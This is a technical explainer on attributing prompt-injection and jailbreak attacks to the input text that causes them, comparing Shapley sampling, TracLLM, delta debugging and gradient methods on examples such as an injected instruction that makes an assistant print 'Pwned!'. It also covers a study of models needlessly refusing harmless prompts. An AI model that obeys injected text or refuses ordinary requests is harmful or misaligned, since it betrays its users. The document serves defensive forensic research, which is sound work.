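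Heavy masking also damages the text that remains. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a passage says where John lives, then where Charlie lives, then that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the sentence about Charlie is removed, "he" refers to John. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model fill each gap with fluent text. This improved ROC-AUC, a standard accuracy measure, by 34–135% over ordinary LIME, depending on the task. Like any replacement text, the filler can itself affect the output.

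Another way to save runs is to choose each mask based on earlier results. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps a running estimate of every weight and its uncertainty. For each new mask, it samples a plausible set of weights and keeps the pieces whose sampled weight is positive. With 40 runs on a set of questions that need several facts, removing the top-scoring sentence lowered the response's log-probability by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.43 for ContextCite. The fitted model is still linear, and because the method tends to keep pieces that look helpful, it may rarely try an input with every copy of an instruction missing.

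When the attacked model is a commercial service, runs may be expensive and probabilities unavailable. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) keeps the service's response fixed and uses a smaller open model to score it under each mask. This requires far fewer calls to the service, but the fitted weights describe the smaller model, and the same attack may not work on that model.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of these surrogates guarantees accurate scores. It offers an alternative that does have a guarantee. The method estimates the effect of removing each token, and the number of runs depends on the accuracy wanted but not on the length of the input. It requires access to the model's internals and assumes that the effects of combinations shrink quickly as the combinations get larger, which may not hold for an attack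 that needs ten pieces together. It also still estimates occlusion scores, so *b* and *c* would again score zero.

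## Shapley sampling and group search

Occlusion tests a piece when all the others are present, and keep-one tests it when all the others are missing. In the four-piece attack, *b* and *c* each matter only when *a* is present and the other statement of Bob's phrase is missing, a case neither method tests. The Shapley value covers every such case because it averages a piece's added effect over all orders in which the pieces could be put into the input. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. Here the pieces are the players, and the outcome function *v* gives the earnings of each group.

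### The formula

In an input of *n* pieces, the Shapley value of piece *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other pieces, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of pieces in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the pieces of *S* come before *i*. The second is the change in the outcome when *i* joins *S*. The order determines only when each piece joins the test, and every piece that is present keeps its original place in the text.

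The same value is a plain average over the *n*! possible orders, as Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, write it:

φ(*i*) = (1/*n*!) · Σ_π [*v*(*P*_π with *i*) − *v*(*P*_π)]

Here *P*_π is the set of pieces that come before *i* in the order π. Zhou and colleagues use the formula to measure how much each family of jailbreaks improves a defense built from these families, but it works the same way for pieces of text. The bracket is the keep-one score minus the result for an empty input when *i* comes first, and the occlusion score when *i* comes last, so the two simpler tests are extreme cases of the formula.

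In the four-piece attack, *d* never changes the outcome, so only the order of the other three matters:

| Order of arrival | Piece that makes the attack work |
|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *b* |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | *c* |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | *a* |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | *a* |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | *a* |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | *a* |

The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for *a*, 1/6 each for *b* and *c*, and 0 for *d*. They add up to 1, the difference in outcome between the full page and an empty one. According to *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), Shapley values are the only scoring rule that meets four conditions together. The scores must add up to this difference, pieces that contribute equally to every set must get equal scores, a piece that never contributes must get zero, and when two outcome functions are added together, their scores must add up too.

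The weights from random half-masks were 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, which add up to 5/4. The two methods differ because a half-mask usually keeps about half of the pieces, while the Shapley formula gives the same total weight to sets of every size. This makes the Shapley formula better suited to an attack that needs ten pieces at once. Half-masks rarely keep all ten, but every Shapley order adds pieces to an empty input until it is full, so the attack begins to work at some point in every order.

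Like the fitted weights, Shapley values don't distinguish two complete copies of an instruction from two halves of a single instruction, since each part gets 1/2 in both cases. An investigator who records the orders in which parts are added can still tell the cases apart, because the credit goes to whichever copy is added first but to whichever half is added last.

### Estimating the value from random orders

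A document of 11,200 words, cut into 100-word passages, has 112 pieces and about 5 × 10³³ subsets. Nobody can run them all, so investigators sample:

1. Put the pieces in a random order.
2. Start with none of them, add one at a time, run the model after each addition, and record the change in *v*.
3. Repeat with new orders, *e* in total, and average each piece's changes.

This takes *e* × *n* runs for *e* orders of *n* passages (560 runs for five orders of 112 passages), plus one for the empty input. The average run contains half of the document, so the total text the model processes grows with the square of the document's length.

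Estimates from only a few orders are rough. Suppose the outcome is yes or no and adding text never stops the attack. Exactly one piece then gets credit in each order, and a piece's estimate is the share of orders in which it gets credit. The true value for *b* is 1/6, so there is a 40% chance that it gets no credit in five orders and looks as harmless as *d*. With twenty orders the chance falls to 3%, but the standard error is still 0.08, half the true value. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) reports that estimates for retrieved documents get much worse when there are few runs, and uses a rule of thumb of ten runs per document. It fits a regression to the runs, as LIME does, with weights that make the result approximate Shapley values.

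Under the same two assumptions, a binary search can find the piece in each order that makes the attack start working. The investigator tests the first half of the order, checks whether the attack works, and keeps halving the range until one piece is left. For 112 passages, this takes 7 runs per order instead of 112. If some text weakens the attack, the search still finds a piece whose addition turns failure into success, but it can miss others in the same order.

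### Scoring individual tokens

A prompt has far more tokens than passages, so methods that score tokens have to limit how many versions of the prompt they test. *TokenSHAP* (2024) has the model answer every version with one token removed, plus a random sample of versions with more tokens removed. According to *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), the method measures how similar each answer's vocabulary is to that of the answer to the full prompt, then scores a token by comparing the average similarity with and without it.

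If the random sample of versions is small, the single removals dominate and this score is close to occlusion, so two copies of an instruction would both score near zero. If the sample is large and every subset is equally likely, the score approaches the Banzhaf value, which random half-masks also estimate, rather than the Shapley value.

Other methods replace the outcome function with one whose exact Shapley values are quick to compute. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model with a lookup table. For every token in the context, the table stores a numerical summary of the words before it. To explain a word in the response, the method finds the entries whose preceding words are most like the response so far and checks whether they predict the same word. On a set of questions with marked sources, it picked the right passage for 92.5% of the key words in answers, against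 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal representations.

But a token can get positive credit only if it is identical to the word being explained. In the four-piece attack, the method could credit "Pwned!" in *b* and *c* but would give no credit to *a*, the instruction an investigator would most want to find.

*MaxShapley* (2025) breaks an answer into key points, has a language model rate how well each source supports each point, and counts only the best source per point. This handles sources that repeat each other and sources that cover different points. It can't represent a case where *a* and *b* work only together, because it never values two sources at more than the sum of their separate values, which are both zero here.

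For models that read images as well as text, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) estimates token scores with a small separate explainer. It holds the prompt template fixed and subtracts the result for each input with none of the scored tokens present, so that differences between templates don't affect the scores. Its outcome function measures how far a token pulls the answer toward what the model would guess from language alone, so explaining an attack would require a different outcome function.

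*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) includes tests on jailbreaks. It studies a defense that makes 500 copies of a prompt, each with a random 40% of the words deleted, labels each copy as harmful or not from the model's response, and takes a vote. Wang and Jia score a word by how often the copies that contain it receive the winning label. The scores need almost no extra computation because the defense has already done the runs, and Wang and Jia prove that the scores rank words in the same order as the vote's Shapley values.

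Between 38% and 66% of the ten words this method ranked highest belonged to the harmful request, depending on the type of jailbreak. With sampled Shapley values for the underlying model, the range was 14% to 65%. Both ranges measure how well a method explains why the defense rejected the prompt. In the parrot play example, a method would get a perfect score by finding the request for the forbidden word, even though the request for a play is what got past the model's refusal.

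### TracLLM

Wang and colleagues keep the attacked model and reduce the number of pieces instead. Their method, TracLLM, returns the *K* passages that contribute most to an output:

1. Cut the context in half, then cut the halves in half, until there are more than *K* groups.
2. Score each group as if it were a single piece, for example by its sampled Shapley value.
3. Keep the *K* groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
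4. Cut each remaining group in half, unless it is already a single passage, and go back to step 2. Stop when all *K* groups are single passages.

With 112 passages and *K* = 5, the search starts with eight groups of 14. It keeps five, cuts them into ten groups of 7, and continues in the same way for five rounds in total. Each order takes at most 48 runs, compared with 112 for ordinary sampling, and the runs get shorter as the search discards text. In general, the number of runs grows as *K* · *e* · log *n* instead of *e* · *n*, and the amount of text the model reads grows in proportion to the document's length rather than its square. For a 40,000-word document, Wang and colleagues estimate that ordinary Shapley sampling with 20 orders takes 18 times as long as TracLLM.

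TracLLM also scores each group by averaging only the largest 20% of its added effects, on the grounds that a text that works only in combination adds nothing in most orders. In the four-piece attack, this raises the score of *a* from 2/3 to 1 and the scores of *b* and *c* from 1/6 to 5/6, while *d* stays at 0.

The drawback of averaging only the largest 20% of changes is that harmless passages can score high by chance. A harmless passage can raise the output's probability a little in some orders and lower it in others. An ordinary average cancels these changes, but the largest 20% of normally distributed noise averages 1.4 standard deviations above zero. Some noise is inevitable because the probability also shifts with input length, as *AttnTrace* (2025) points out. In tests by Wang and colleagues, averaging only the largest changes still helped overall. The gains were usually slight, but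 the largest raised precision from 0.78 to 0.90.

The final version of TracLLM runs the search three times, once each with keep-one, occlusion and Shapley scores. It doubles the occlusion scores, which tend to be smaller, and then gives each passage the highest of its three scores. No single type of score was best in every setting, and the combination did about as well as the best one or better. When a service doesn't provide probabilities, TracLLM instead compares the wording of new responses with that of the original.

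### When the guarantee applies

Wang and colleagues proved that TracLLM finds the responsible texts in the unanimity game, where all of them must be present, and in the existence game, where any one is enough. The proof assumes a yes-or-no outcome and exact Shapley values. A group with no responsible text never changes the outcome, so its value is zero. A group with at least one has a positive value, because it changes the outcome when it arrives last in a unanimity game or first in an existence game. There can't be more positive groups than responsible texts, so if *K* is at least the number of responsible texts, every positive group survives every round.

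Group search can miss a piece that the attacker wrote. This can happen with the four-piece attack, which fits neither game, if it has four more harmless pieces and *K* is 3, so that the search starts with four groups of two. If *a* and *c* fall in the same group, that group works alone, and the group containing *b* adds nothing to it. The group with *b* then ties at zero with two harmless groups for the two remaining places, so it has a one in three chance of being dropped. The search still finds *a* and *c*, which are enough to reproduce the attack.

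A more serious failure occurs when an attack needs more than *K* texts. Suppose it needs ten passages scattered through a document, and *K* is 5. The first round discards three of the eight groups, which almost certainly contain some of the ten passages. The remaining text can't produce the output, so in a yes-or-no test every later score is zero and the final choice is arbitrary. Extra copies of an instruction are easier to handle. Wang and colleagues inserted the same instruction ten times, then repeatedly ran the search and removed what it found until the output changed. This took 2.11 searches on average and reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 1%.

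Both games also assume that no other text affects the output. In tests where the attacker plants false documents in a database the model searches, the model gave the attacker's answer to 5–17% of the questions even without an attack. In those cases the planted documents weren't necessary, so neither definition holds. Other text can also weaken an attack. If a group contains both the injected instruction and a sentence that counteracts it, the group may score low enough for the search to discard it.

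Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker would find it hard to write text that works and also escapes TracLLM, but this follows only where the conditions hold. They tested 13 existing attacks, none of which was designed to defeat this search.

### The main experiment

The main test uses 100 documents from each of three collections: Wikipedia paragraphs with questions that need several facts (MuSiQue, averaging 11,214 words per document), stories (NarrativeQA, 18,409 words) and meeting transcripts (QMSum, 10,614 words). For each document, the researchers wrote an instruction to give a particular wrong answer to the user's question and inserted it at five random places. They cut the result into 100-word passages and used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, both as the model under attack and for the analysis.

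Each method returned five passages. Precision is the share of returned passages that contained injected words, and recall is the share of all passages with injected words that the method returned. The researchers gave Shapley sampling five orders and ContextCite 500 masks so that each would use about as much compute as TracLLM. The table gives precision / recall, then average seconds per output.

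| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | MuSiQue time (s) | NarrativeQA time (s) | QMSum time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.15 | 192 | 464 | 182 |
| Shapley | 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.62 | 456 | 1,043 | 418 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.70 | 411 | 648 | 362 |
| Keep-one | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
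| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 404 | 645 | 359 |

Recall can't reach 1 here. Some copies of the instruction straddle two passages, so the precision and recall figures imply about six affected passages per MuSiQue document. A method that returns five can't do better than about 0.82. (*AttnTrace*, which uses the model's attention, comes close, with 0.99 / 0.81 in 22 seconds.)

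Keep-one, the simplest method, finds nearly all copies of the instruction because each copy works alone. It does as well as TracLLM, the most elaborate method, and is about 100 times faster because each of its runs contains only one passage. Occlusion finds few copies because removing one leaves four others.

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, also accounts for the Shapley result. In an idealized version of the test, only the first of the five copies to arrive in each order gets any credit. Each copy has a one-in-five chance of being first, so its chance of getting credit in at least one of five orders is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Copies that are never first tie with the harmless passages at zero. The measured precision on MuSiQue was 0.68. With 20 orders, the calculation gives 99%, and Wang and colleagues measured 0.95, with each output taking 1,876 seconds. The low score in the table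 therefore seems to come mostly from taking too few samples, not from a flaw in the Shapley value.

The same reasoning applies to ContextCite, since only about 16 of its 500 masks show what happens when all five copies are absent.

TracLLM's score is harder to interpret because keep-one is one of its three components and would have been enough alone on this test. TracLLM does better with fewer copies. With a single injected instruction, its recall averaged 0.93 over the three collections, against 0.84 for keep-one. One possible reason is that some instructions were split across two passages, neither of which worked alone.

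The removal test is stronger evidence that TracLLM finds causes. With three copies of the instruction, deleting the five passages TracLLM returned cut the attack success rate from 77% to 3% on MuSiQue, from 96% to 2% on NarrativeQA and from 88% to 0% on QMSum.

The results are closer together for false documents planted in a database. Here each passage is a retrieved text, and five of the 50 are the attacker's. On one set of questions, precision was 0.87 for keep-one, 0.82 for Shapley sampling and 0.89 for TracLLM, but only 0.24 for occlusion.

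One can also ask a language model which passages led to the answer. GPT-4o scored 0.74 / 0.60 on MuSiQue this way, but only 0.56 / 0.36 when the attacker added text designed to misdirect the citations. Methods that compare outcomes don't rely on the model's account of itself, so such text can't mislead them in the same direct way.

### Payloads whose parts must work together

The main experiment did not test payloads whose parts must work together, because every copy of the instruction was complete. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on MuSiQue with two injected texts. One gave Bob's favorite phrase, and the other was an instruction to answer the question with that phrase. They used GPT-4o-mini, which was better than the 8-billion-parameter model at combining information. The attack worked 65% of the time.

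Keep-one had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.14, while TracLLM had 0.43 and 0.95. A precision of 0.43 is nearly the highest possible, since each method returned five passages and only about two contained injected text. When two false documents worked together in a similar way, recall was 0.36 for keep-one and 0.91 for TracLLM.

This confirms that keep-one fails when the parts depend on each other. It doesn't show that such attacks need group search, because Wang and colleagues compared TracLLM only with keep-one. Removing either text should stop the attack, so occlusion should find both, with one run per passage and one for the full input.

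Both simple tests fail on an attack that has several copies, each split into parts. Wang and colleagues included instructions split across two neighboring passages and inserted one, three or five times, but they report only the average of these results and those for unsplit instructions.

Sampling is also less efficient when the copies are split. If there are five split copies and each half works only with its own partner, each of the ten passages has a Shapley value of 1/10. Twenty orders would have an 88% chance of crediting a given passage at least once, compared with 99% for five complete copies. Five orders would have only a 41% chance. A search that returns five passages would also leave out at least half of the payload, whatever their scores.

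## Searching for the smallest input that still works

Scores rank the pieces of an input but don't show which pieces would be enough to reproduce the attack. TracLLM's group search comes closer, although the investigator has to choose in advance how many passages it returns. Delta debugging, a method from software testing, keeps cutting the input as long as the attack still works and stops when removing any single remaining piece would make the attack fail.

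### Shrinking crash reports

In July 1999 the developers of the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 bug reports that nobody had simplified. A typical report included a whole web page that crashed the browser, and somebody had to find which part of the page caused the crash. The project asked volunteers to do this by hand and offered a signed T-shirt for every 20 reports they simplified.

Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt automated the work. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* describes a page with 896 lines of HTML that crashed Mozilla when a user printed it. Their program reduced the page to a single SELECT tag, which draws a menu. It also cut a sequence of 95 user actions that ended in a crash to the three needed to cause it. The two reductions together took 139 automated tests and 35 minutes on a computer of the time. In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller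 and Hildebrandt (2025) look back on the method and say its most popular use is reducing program inputs.

The method needs only a test for whether the failure occurs. For a prompt injection, the input is the page the assistant read, and the appearance of "Pwned!" counts as the failure.

### The ddmin algorithm

The standard version, ddmin, requires an attack that works on the full input and doesn't work on an empty one. It then follows these steps:

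1. Divide the pieces into two groups of about equal size.
2. Run the model on each group alone. If the attack works with one group, discard everything else and return to step 1 with that group.
3. If no group works alone, leave out one group at a time. If the attack works without some group, discard that group and return to step 2 with the others.
4. If neither step shrinks the input, split the groups in half and return to step 2.
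5. Stop when every group is a single piece and neither step removes anything.

Step 2 is a keep-one test on groups, and step 3 is occlusion on groups. Unlike the earlier methods, ddmin makes each cut permanent, so later tests run on a shorter input.

The result is 1-minimal, meaning that the attack stops working if any single piece is removed, but it may not be the smallest input that works. To be sure of finding the smallest, an investigator would have to test every subset, and 50 pieces have about 10¹⁵ subsets. A 1-minimal result can even contain a smaller working input. Suppose an attack consists of an opening tag, two sentences that are both needed, and a closing tag, and that the model ignores the text if a tag is unmatched. Removing any one of these four pieces stops the attack, so ddmin returns all four, although the two sentences would work without the tags.

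Zeller gives the number of tests for *n* pieces as *n*² + 3*n* in the worst case and log₂ *n* in the best. For 50 pieces, that is 2,650 tests in the worst case and about 6 in the best. The best case requires a single piece that works alone, such as one complete copy of an instruction. Kumbhakern, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Dr. DD* that many of the usual tests are avoidable. After a successful cut, ddmin retries groups it has already tried, but the guarantee requires this only once the groups are single pieces. On a set of XML files, postponing these repeats cut the number of tests to 1.7% of what a ddmin variant needed, with results of the same quality.

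### One payload among several

In the four-piece attack, *a* asks for Bob's favorite phrase, *b* and *c* both state it, and *d* is about a meeting. What ddmin finds depends on the order in which it groups the pieces. (As with Shapley orders, the pieces that remain keep their original places in the text.)

| Order | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | {*a*, *b*} works; {*a*} and {*b*} fail | {*a*, *b*} |
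| *a*, *c*, *b*, *d* | {*a*, *c*} works; {*a*} and {*c*} fail | {*a*, *c*} |
| *a*, *d*, *b*, *c* | {*a*, *d*}, {*b*, *c*}, all four single pieces and {*b*, *c*, *d*} fail; {*a*, *b*, *c*} works; {*a*, *c*} works | {*a*, *c*} |

Both results are payloads, but neither output shows that the other exists. An investigator who treats {*a*, *b*} as the whole attack would wrongly conclude that *c* is harmless.

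Running ddmin with several random orders can find both results. Because *b* and *c* are interchangeable, half of the 24 orders lead to each, so five random orders have a 94% chance of finding both. Payloads that few orders lead to would take more runs to find.

Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, list three assumptions behind delta debugging. Unambiguity says that if two subsets both work, the pieces they share must also work. It fails here because {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*} both work but share only *a*, which does nothing alone. The other two assumptions are consistency, which says that every test has a definite answer, and monotonicity, which says that adding pieces to a subset that works never stops it from working. Language models can violate both.

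### Random outputs

A lucky success can make ddmin discard a necessary piece, which it never restores. Suppose an input missing a necessary piece still succeeds in 5% of runs. If the search makes 50 such tests with one run each, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds and a necessary piece is lost. An unlucky failure is less serious because it only leaves an unnecessary piece in place, and a later test may still remove it.

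Repeating each test and setting a threshold makes wrong cuts less likely. In *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026) run every candidate *N* times and accept it only if the failure appears more than *K* times. Requiring at least three successes in five runs would reduce the chance of a wrong cut in the example from 92% to about 6%. This takes five times as many runs and misses more valid cuts when the attack is unreliable. An input that succeeds 60% of the time would pass only 68% of the time.

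A threshold also lets the attack weaken gradually. An attack that starts with a 95% success rate can lose a little with every cut and end at 60% without clearly failing the check. The investigator should therefore measure the final input again with many fresh runs, then test the removal of each remaining piece in turn with the same number of runs. The total number of runs stays manageable because few pieces remain.

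In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) use a stricter test when they shrink the worked example in a prompt. They accept a cut only if the model's output matches the original twice in a row. If the first output matches but the second doesn't, they treat the result as unresolved and keep the text. Even so, when they ran the final prompts ten more times at temperature zero, only four of six models gave the right output every time.

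### When removing more text restores the attack

The attack with the two tags violates monotonicity. Removing one tag stops it, and removing the other as well brings it back. A page might also contain a warning that weakens an injection, so a subset without the warning works better than the full page. In such cases ddmin can stop early, and the usual shortcut of skipping every subset of a failed input can miss a subset that works.

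Tao and Xue's method counts how often the tests so far have been consistent with monotonicity. The more often they have, the more often it skips subsets of failed inputs. In tests on computer programs, it took 59% less time than one established tool and left slightly smaller results. For an attack with many reversals, it would skip few subsets. Testing pairs of the remaining pieces at the end is a more direct check and would find the two unnecessary tags. With ten pieces left, there are only 45 pairs to test.

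### Success for a different reason

A reduced input can also pass the test without being the same attack. Suppose the user asked for a summary of the page, and the investigator's test only checks whether the response contains "Pwned!". With a real model, *b* alone might pass, because an accurate summary of a page that says only "Bob's favorite phrase is 'Pwned!'" would include the phrase. The search would report *b* as the payload and discard *a*, the instruction that hijacked the assistant.

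The test must therefore check that the attacker's goal is reached in the same way. It could require the response to be exactly "Pwned!", or a tool call to contain the attacker's account number. It could also rerun the reduced page with a different user request. If the user asks for the meeting date and the assistant still prints "Pwned!", it isn't summarizing the page. Alfageeh and colleagues similarly require each shortened example to work on two separate inputs.

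### Using fewer tests

If every test takes five or twenty runs, the number of tests matters more. Probabilistic delta debugging, or ProbDD, gives each piece the same initial probability *p* of being necessary. It then removes a group of *s* pieces, choosing *s* to maximize the expected number of pieces removed:

*s* · (1 − *p*)^*s*

If the failure persists without the group, the algorithm removes the group permanently. Otherwise, it restores the group and raises *p*, the estimated probability that a piece is needed, for each piece in it. Starting from *p* = 0.25, the algorithm tries groups of four. If no removal in a round succeeds, *p* rises to 0.37 and the groups shrink to two. After another such round, *p* rises to 0.61 and the algorithm tests pieces one at a time.

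*Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared the algorithms on 76 inputs, including programs that crash compilers. ProbDD needed 52% fewer tests and 27% less time than ddmin, but it doesn't guarantee a 1-minimal result. On the compiler inputs, 1.1% of its searches left something that one more removal could have eliminated. Repeating the search until nothing changes reduces this problem.

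The probabilities matter little. They rise by a factor of about 1.58 per round whatever the input, and Zhang and colleagues got equally good results by replacing them with a simple counter. The savings come from skipping tests that rarely succeed, especially those that keep one small group and discard the rest. These made up 54% of ddmin's tests on the compiler inputs, and only 9 of 490,896 succeeded.

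Those tests could be much more useful for injections, because a complete instruction still works without the rest of the page, while a small part of a C program usually won't compile. In the TracLLM experiments, keep-one found nearly every such copy. An investigator who suspects a complete instruction should therefore start with ddmin's step 2, and consider ProbDD if that finds nothing.

ProbDD also doesn't handle random outputs, so each test still needs repeated runs. Its probabilities describe how likely each piece is to be necessary, not how often the model gives the same answer.

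### Smallest sufficient subset and smallest blocking set

ddmin finds a sufficient subset, which reproduces the attack. To find a blocking set, which stops the attack when removed, an investigator can run the same algorithm on the list of removals. The test becomes "does the attack fail without these pieces?", and the search looks for a small set of removals that passes.

On the four-piece attack, the order determines which of the two minimal blocking sets the search finds. The order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* leads to {*a*} after two tests, and *b*, *c*, *a*, *d* leads to {*b*, *c*}.

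The smallest sufficient set and the smallest blocking set can differ greatly in size. If a page has five complete copies of an instruction, one copy is sufficient, but all five must be removed to block the attack. If an attack needs ten passages together, the smallest sufficient set has ten pieces, and removing any one of them blocks it. Deleting the payload that ddmin found may not stop the attack, because other copies may remain. The investigator may then have to repeat the search and deletion, as Wang and colleagues did with TracLLM.

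A related version of delta debugging takes an input that works and one that fails, then shrinks the first and enlarges the second until they differ as little as possible. For the Mozilla page, this took seven tests and narrowed the difference to a single character, the opening bracket of the SELECT tag. The method suits the question of why the parrot play worked when the plain request failed, since the investigator already has both inputs. The difference it finds depends on where the search ends. On the four-piece page, the search could end with {*a*}, which fails, and {*a*, *b*}, which works. The result would then be only *b*, even though *a* is just as necessary.

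### Needless refusals

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses delta debugging on harmless prompts that a model wrongly refuses. For example, in "How do I kill a python process running in the background?", the search isolates the word "kill". The model answers when "terminate" replaces it.

Their algorithm divides a prompt into sentences, then divides the last remaining sentence into words. It removes a block and tests what is left, so it tests a block alone only when nothing else remains. A small model judges whether each response is a refusal, and it agreed with human experts on 394 of 400 responses. On two sets of short prompts, averaging about 8 and 18 words, the search took 11 and 18 calls to the model. These figures don't show how many calls a long web page would need.

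The repair results show the difference between a sufficient subset and a blocking set. The researchers had GPT-4o reword only the fragment that the search had found. Averaged over six models, this fixed 86% of the refusals in the dataset with shorter prompts, but only 52% in the one with longer prompts. Rewording the whole prompt fixed 83% and 64%, respectively. Some of the longer prompts probably contained other triggers that the search missed because it returns only one fragment. In other cases, the new wording may have been as likely to trigger a refusal as the old.

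The experiments also suggest that a fragment's effect depends on the surrounding text. Each fragment had been enough to cause a refusal when the model saw it alone. But when the researchers wrote new, harmless prompts around the fragments, one model refused only 30% of the prompts built on a single fragment and 38% of those that combined two. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe a fragment as a minimal sufficient trigger, not as the unique root cause.

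### Following the model's own references

Zhu and colleagues at Amazon shorten the search through long inputs by asking the model which parts it used. They wrap each sentence or paragraph in a unique label, which they call a semantic marker, and instruct the model to cite the labels in its reasoning. Delta debugging then searches only the cited parts.

They used this on an internal system that compares contracts with the data that staff enter from them. The system kept reporting that identical account numbers were different. The input had 502 marked paragraphs, of which the model cited 21. The search reduced these to three in 28 runs: an instruction, a line of the contract and a line of data. The instruction required a strict match, so the system treated "1111-2222-3333" and "111122223333" as different numbers. An AI coding tool fixed the problem by changing 36 of 29,516 tokens.

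Reproducing the error required all three paragraphs, but changing the instruction alone prevented it. The paper's introduction describes a search for the smallest set whose removal corrects the answer, which would be a blocking set. However, its algorithm finds a sufficient set, meaning one that is enough to reproduce the error.

Most of the reduction, from 502 paragraphs to 21, relied on the model's citations. To check whether citations identify the text a model needs, Zhu and colleagues gave 11 models questions about invented family trees. Every model answered all the questions correctly when given only the sentences it had cited. When those sentences were removed, ten models answered at most 5% correctly, and the eleventh answered 23% correctly because it found longer routes through the family tree.

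An attacker could interfere with this step, because a piece that the model doesn't cite never enters the search, and Wang and colleagues found that planted text made GPT-4o's citations much less accurate. The search also keeps the full input available to the model. It starts the model's answer with a shortened list of references and lets the model continue, so a paragraph dropped from the list can still influence the answer. When analyzing an attack, it would be safer to delete the uncited paragraphs first and confirm that the attack still works.

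For errors that appear only in some runs, the same labels support a simpler calculation:

score(*s*) = share of failing runs that cite *s* − share of passing runs that cite *s*

A paragraph cited in every failing run and no passing run scores 1. In the contract system, the score pointed to an instruction that didn't say whether an amendment overrides the main contract. After a correction, all ten runs gave the right answer. An investigator could apply the formula, without editing the page, to an injection that succeeds 60% of the time. But the score measures correlation, so a high-scoring paragraph still needs a removal test.

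### Minimal inputs that look meaningless

Reduced inputs are often hard for people to interpret. In *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications*, Lee, Riener and De Micheli (2022) shrink circuit designs that crash chip-design software and report that the results are usually unrecognizable. They see this as an advantage, because companies can share a bug without revealing a commercial design. A reduced attack still works, so it isn't safe to share in the same way.

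Some of the fragments from DDOR are equally odd, such as "some questionable methods taxes?" and "creating a duplicate ethical?", which keep a few suspicious words but lose the sentence around them. People can still guess why a model refused these fragments, but it is harder to tell what they mean as requests, or whether the model refused them for the same reason it refused the full prompt.

Alfageeh and colleagues measured more clearly how much text a model can do without. They started with a 1,749-character worked example that shows a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two temperatures, the search removed 38% to 87% of the characters, with an average of 65%. It removed most of the notes explaining how one request related to the next, and kept more of the labels and formulas. These figures come from a single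 example and two test inputs, so they could be quite different for other prompts.

The text that remained after shortening was partly specific to the model. Alfageeh and colleagues gave each model's shortened example to the other five models at temperature zero. In 8 of the 30 combinations, the second model produced no valid output, and one model's example worked on none of the others. The examples that transferred best were among the longest. An investigator who minimizes an attack on a cheaper substitute may discard text that the attack needs to work on the target model, so they should confirm the result on the target model.

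## Gradients, attention and internal activations

The methods described so far all change the input, rerun the model and compare the outcomes. An investigator who has the model's weights can also examine the calculations that produced the output. One run produces measurements for every token, so one or a few passes can replace hundreds of reruns. On long documents where TracLLM took about 400 seconds per output, averaging the model's attention took 2 seconds.

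Almost all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers called a vector. The model updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens into later ones. The vector at the last position of the input, after the final layer, determines the first token of the reply. Investigators use three tools to study this process:

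- A gradient measures how much the output would change if a token's vector changed slightly.
- An attention weight measures how much a head draws on one token when it updates another.
- Activation patching copies internal values from one run into another to see whether the output changes.

Gradients and attention weights describe a run that nobody has altered. Only patching is an experiment, so it gives more direct evidence of cause.

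### Gradients and the opening words of a reply

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, use gradients to find the tokens in a jailbreak that matter most for getting the model to comply. *Dagger Behind Smile* (2025), a paper about another jailbreak, sets out the formulas. The method starts from a fixed reply *y*, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." Its loss is low when the model is likely to give that reply to the prompt *x*:

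loss(*x*) = −log *P*(*y* | *x*)

The score of token *i* is the length of the gradient with respect to that token's vector *x*ᵢ:

influence(*i*) = ‖∇_*x*ᵢ log *P*(*y* | *x*)‖₂

The method highlights a chosen share of the tokens, those with the highest scores. It needs only one query to the model, because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every token. Hu and colleagues then weaken the highlighted tokens as a defense.

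The method assumes that a jailbreak works by getting the model to begin with agreement. That is true of some attacks, but the parrot play might open with a stage direction, and an injected page can make an assistant print "Pwned!" without getting it to agree to anything. An investigator could replace the fixed reply with the model's actual response, so that the score is specific to the attack being studied.

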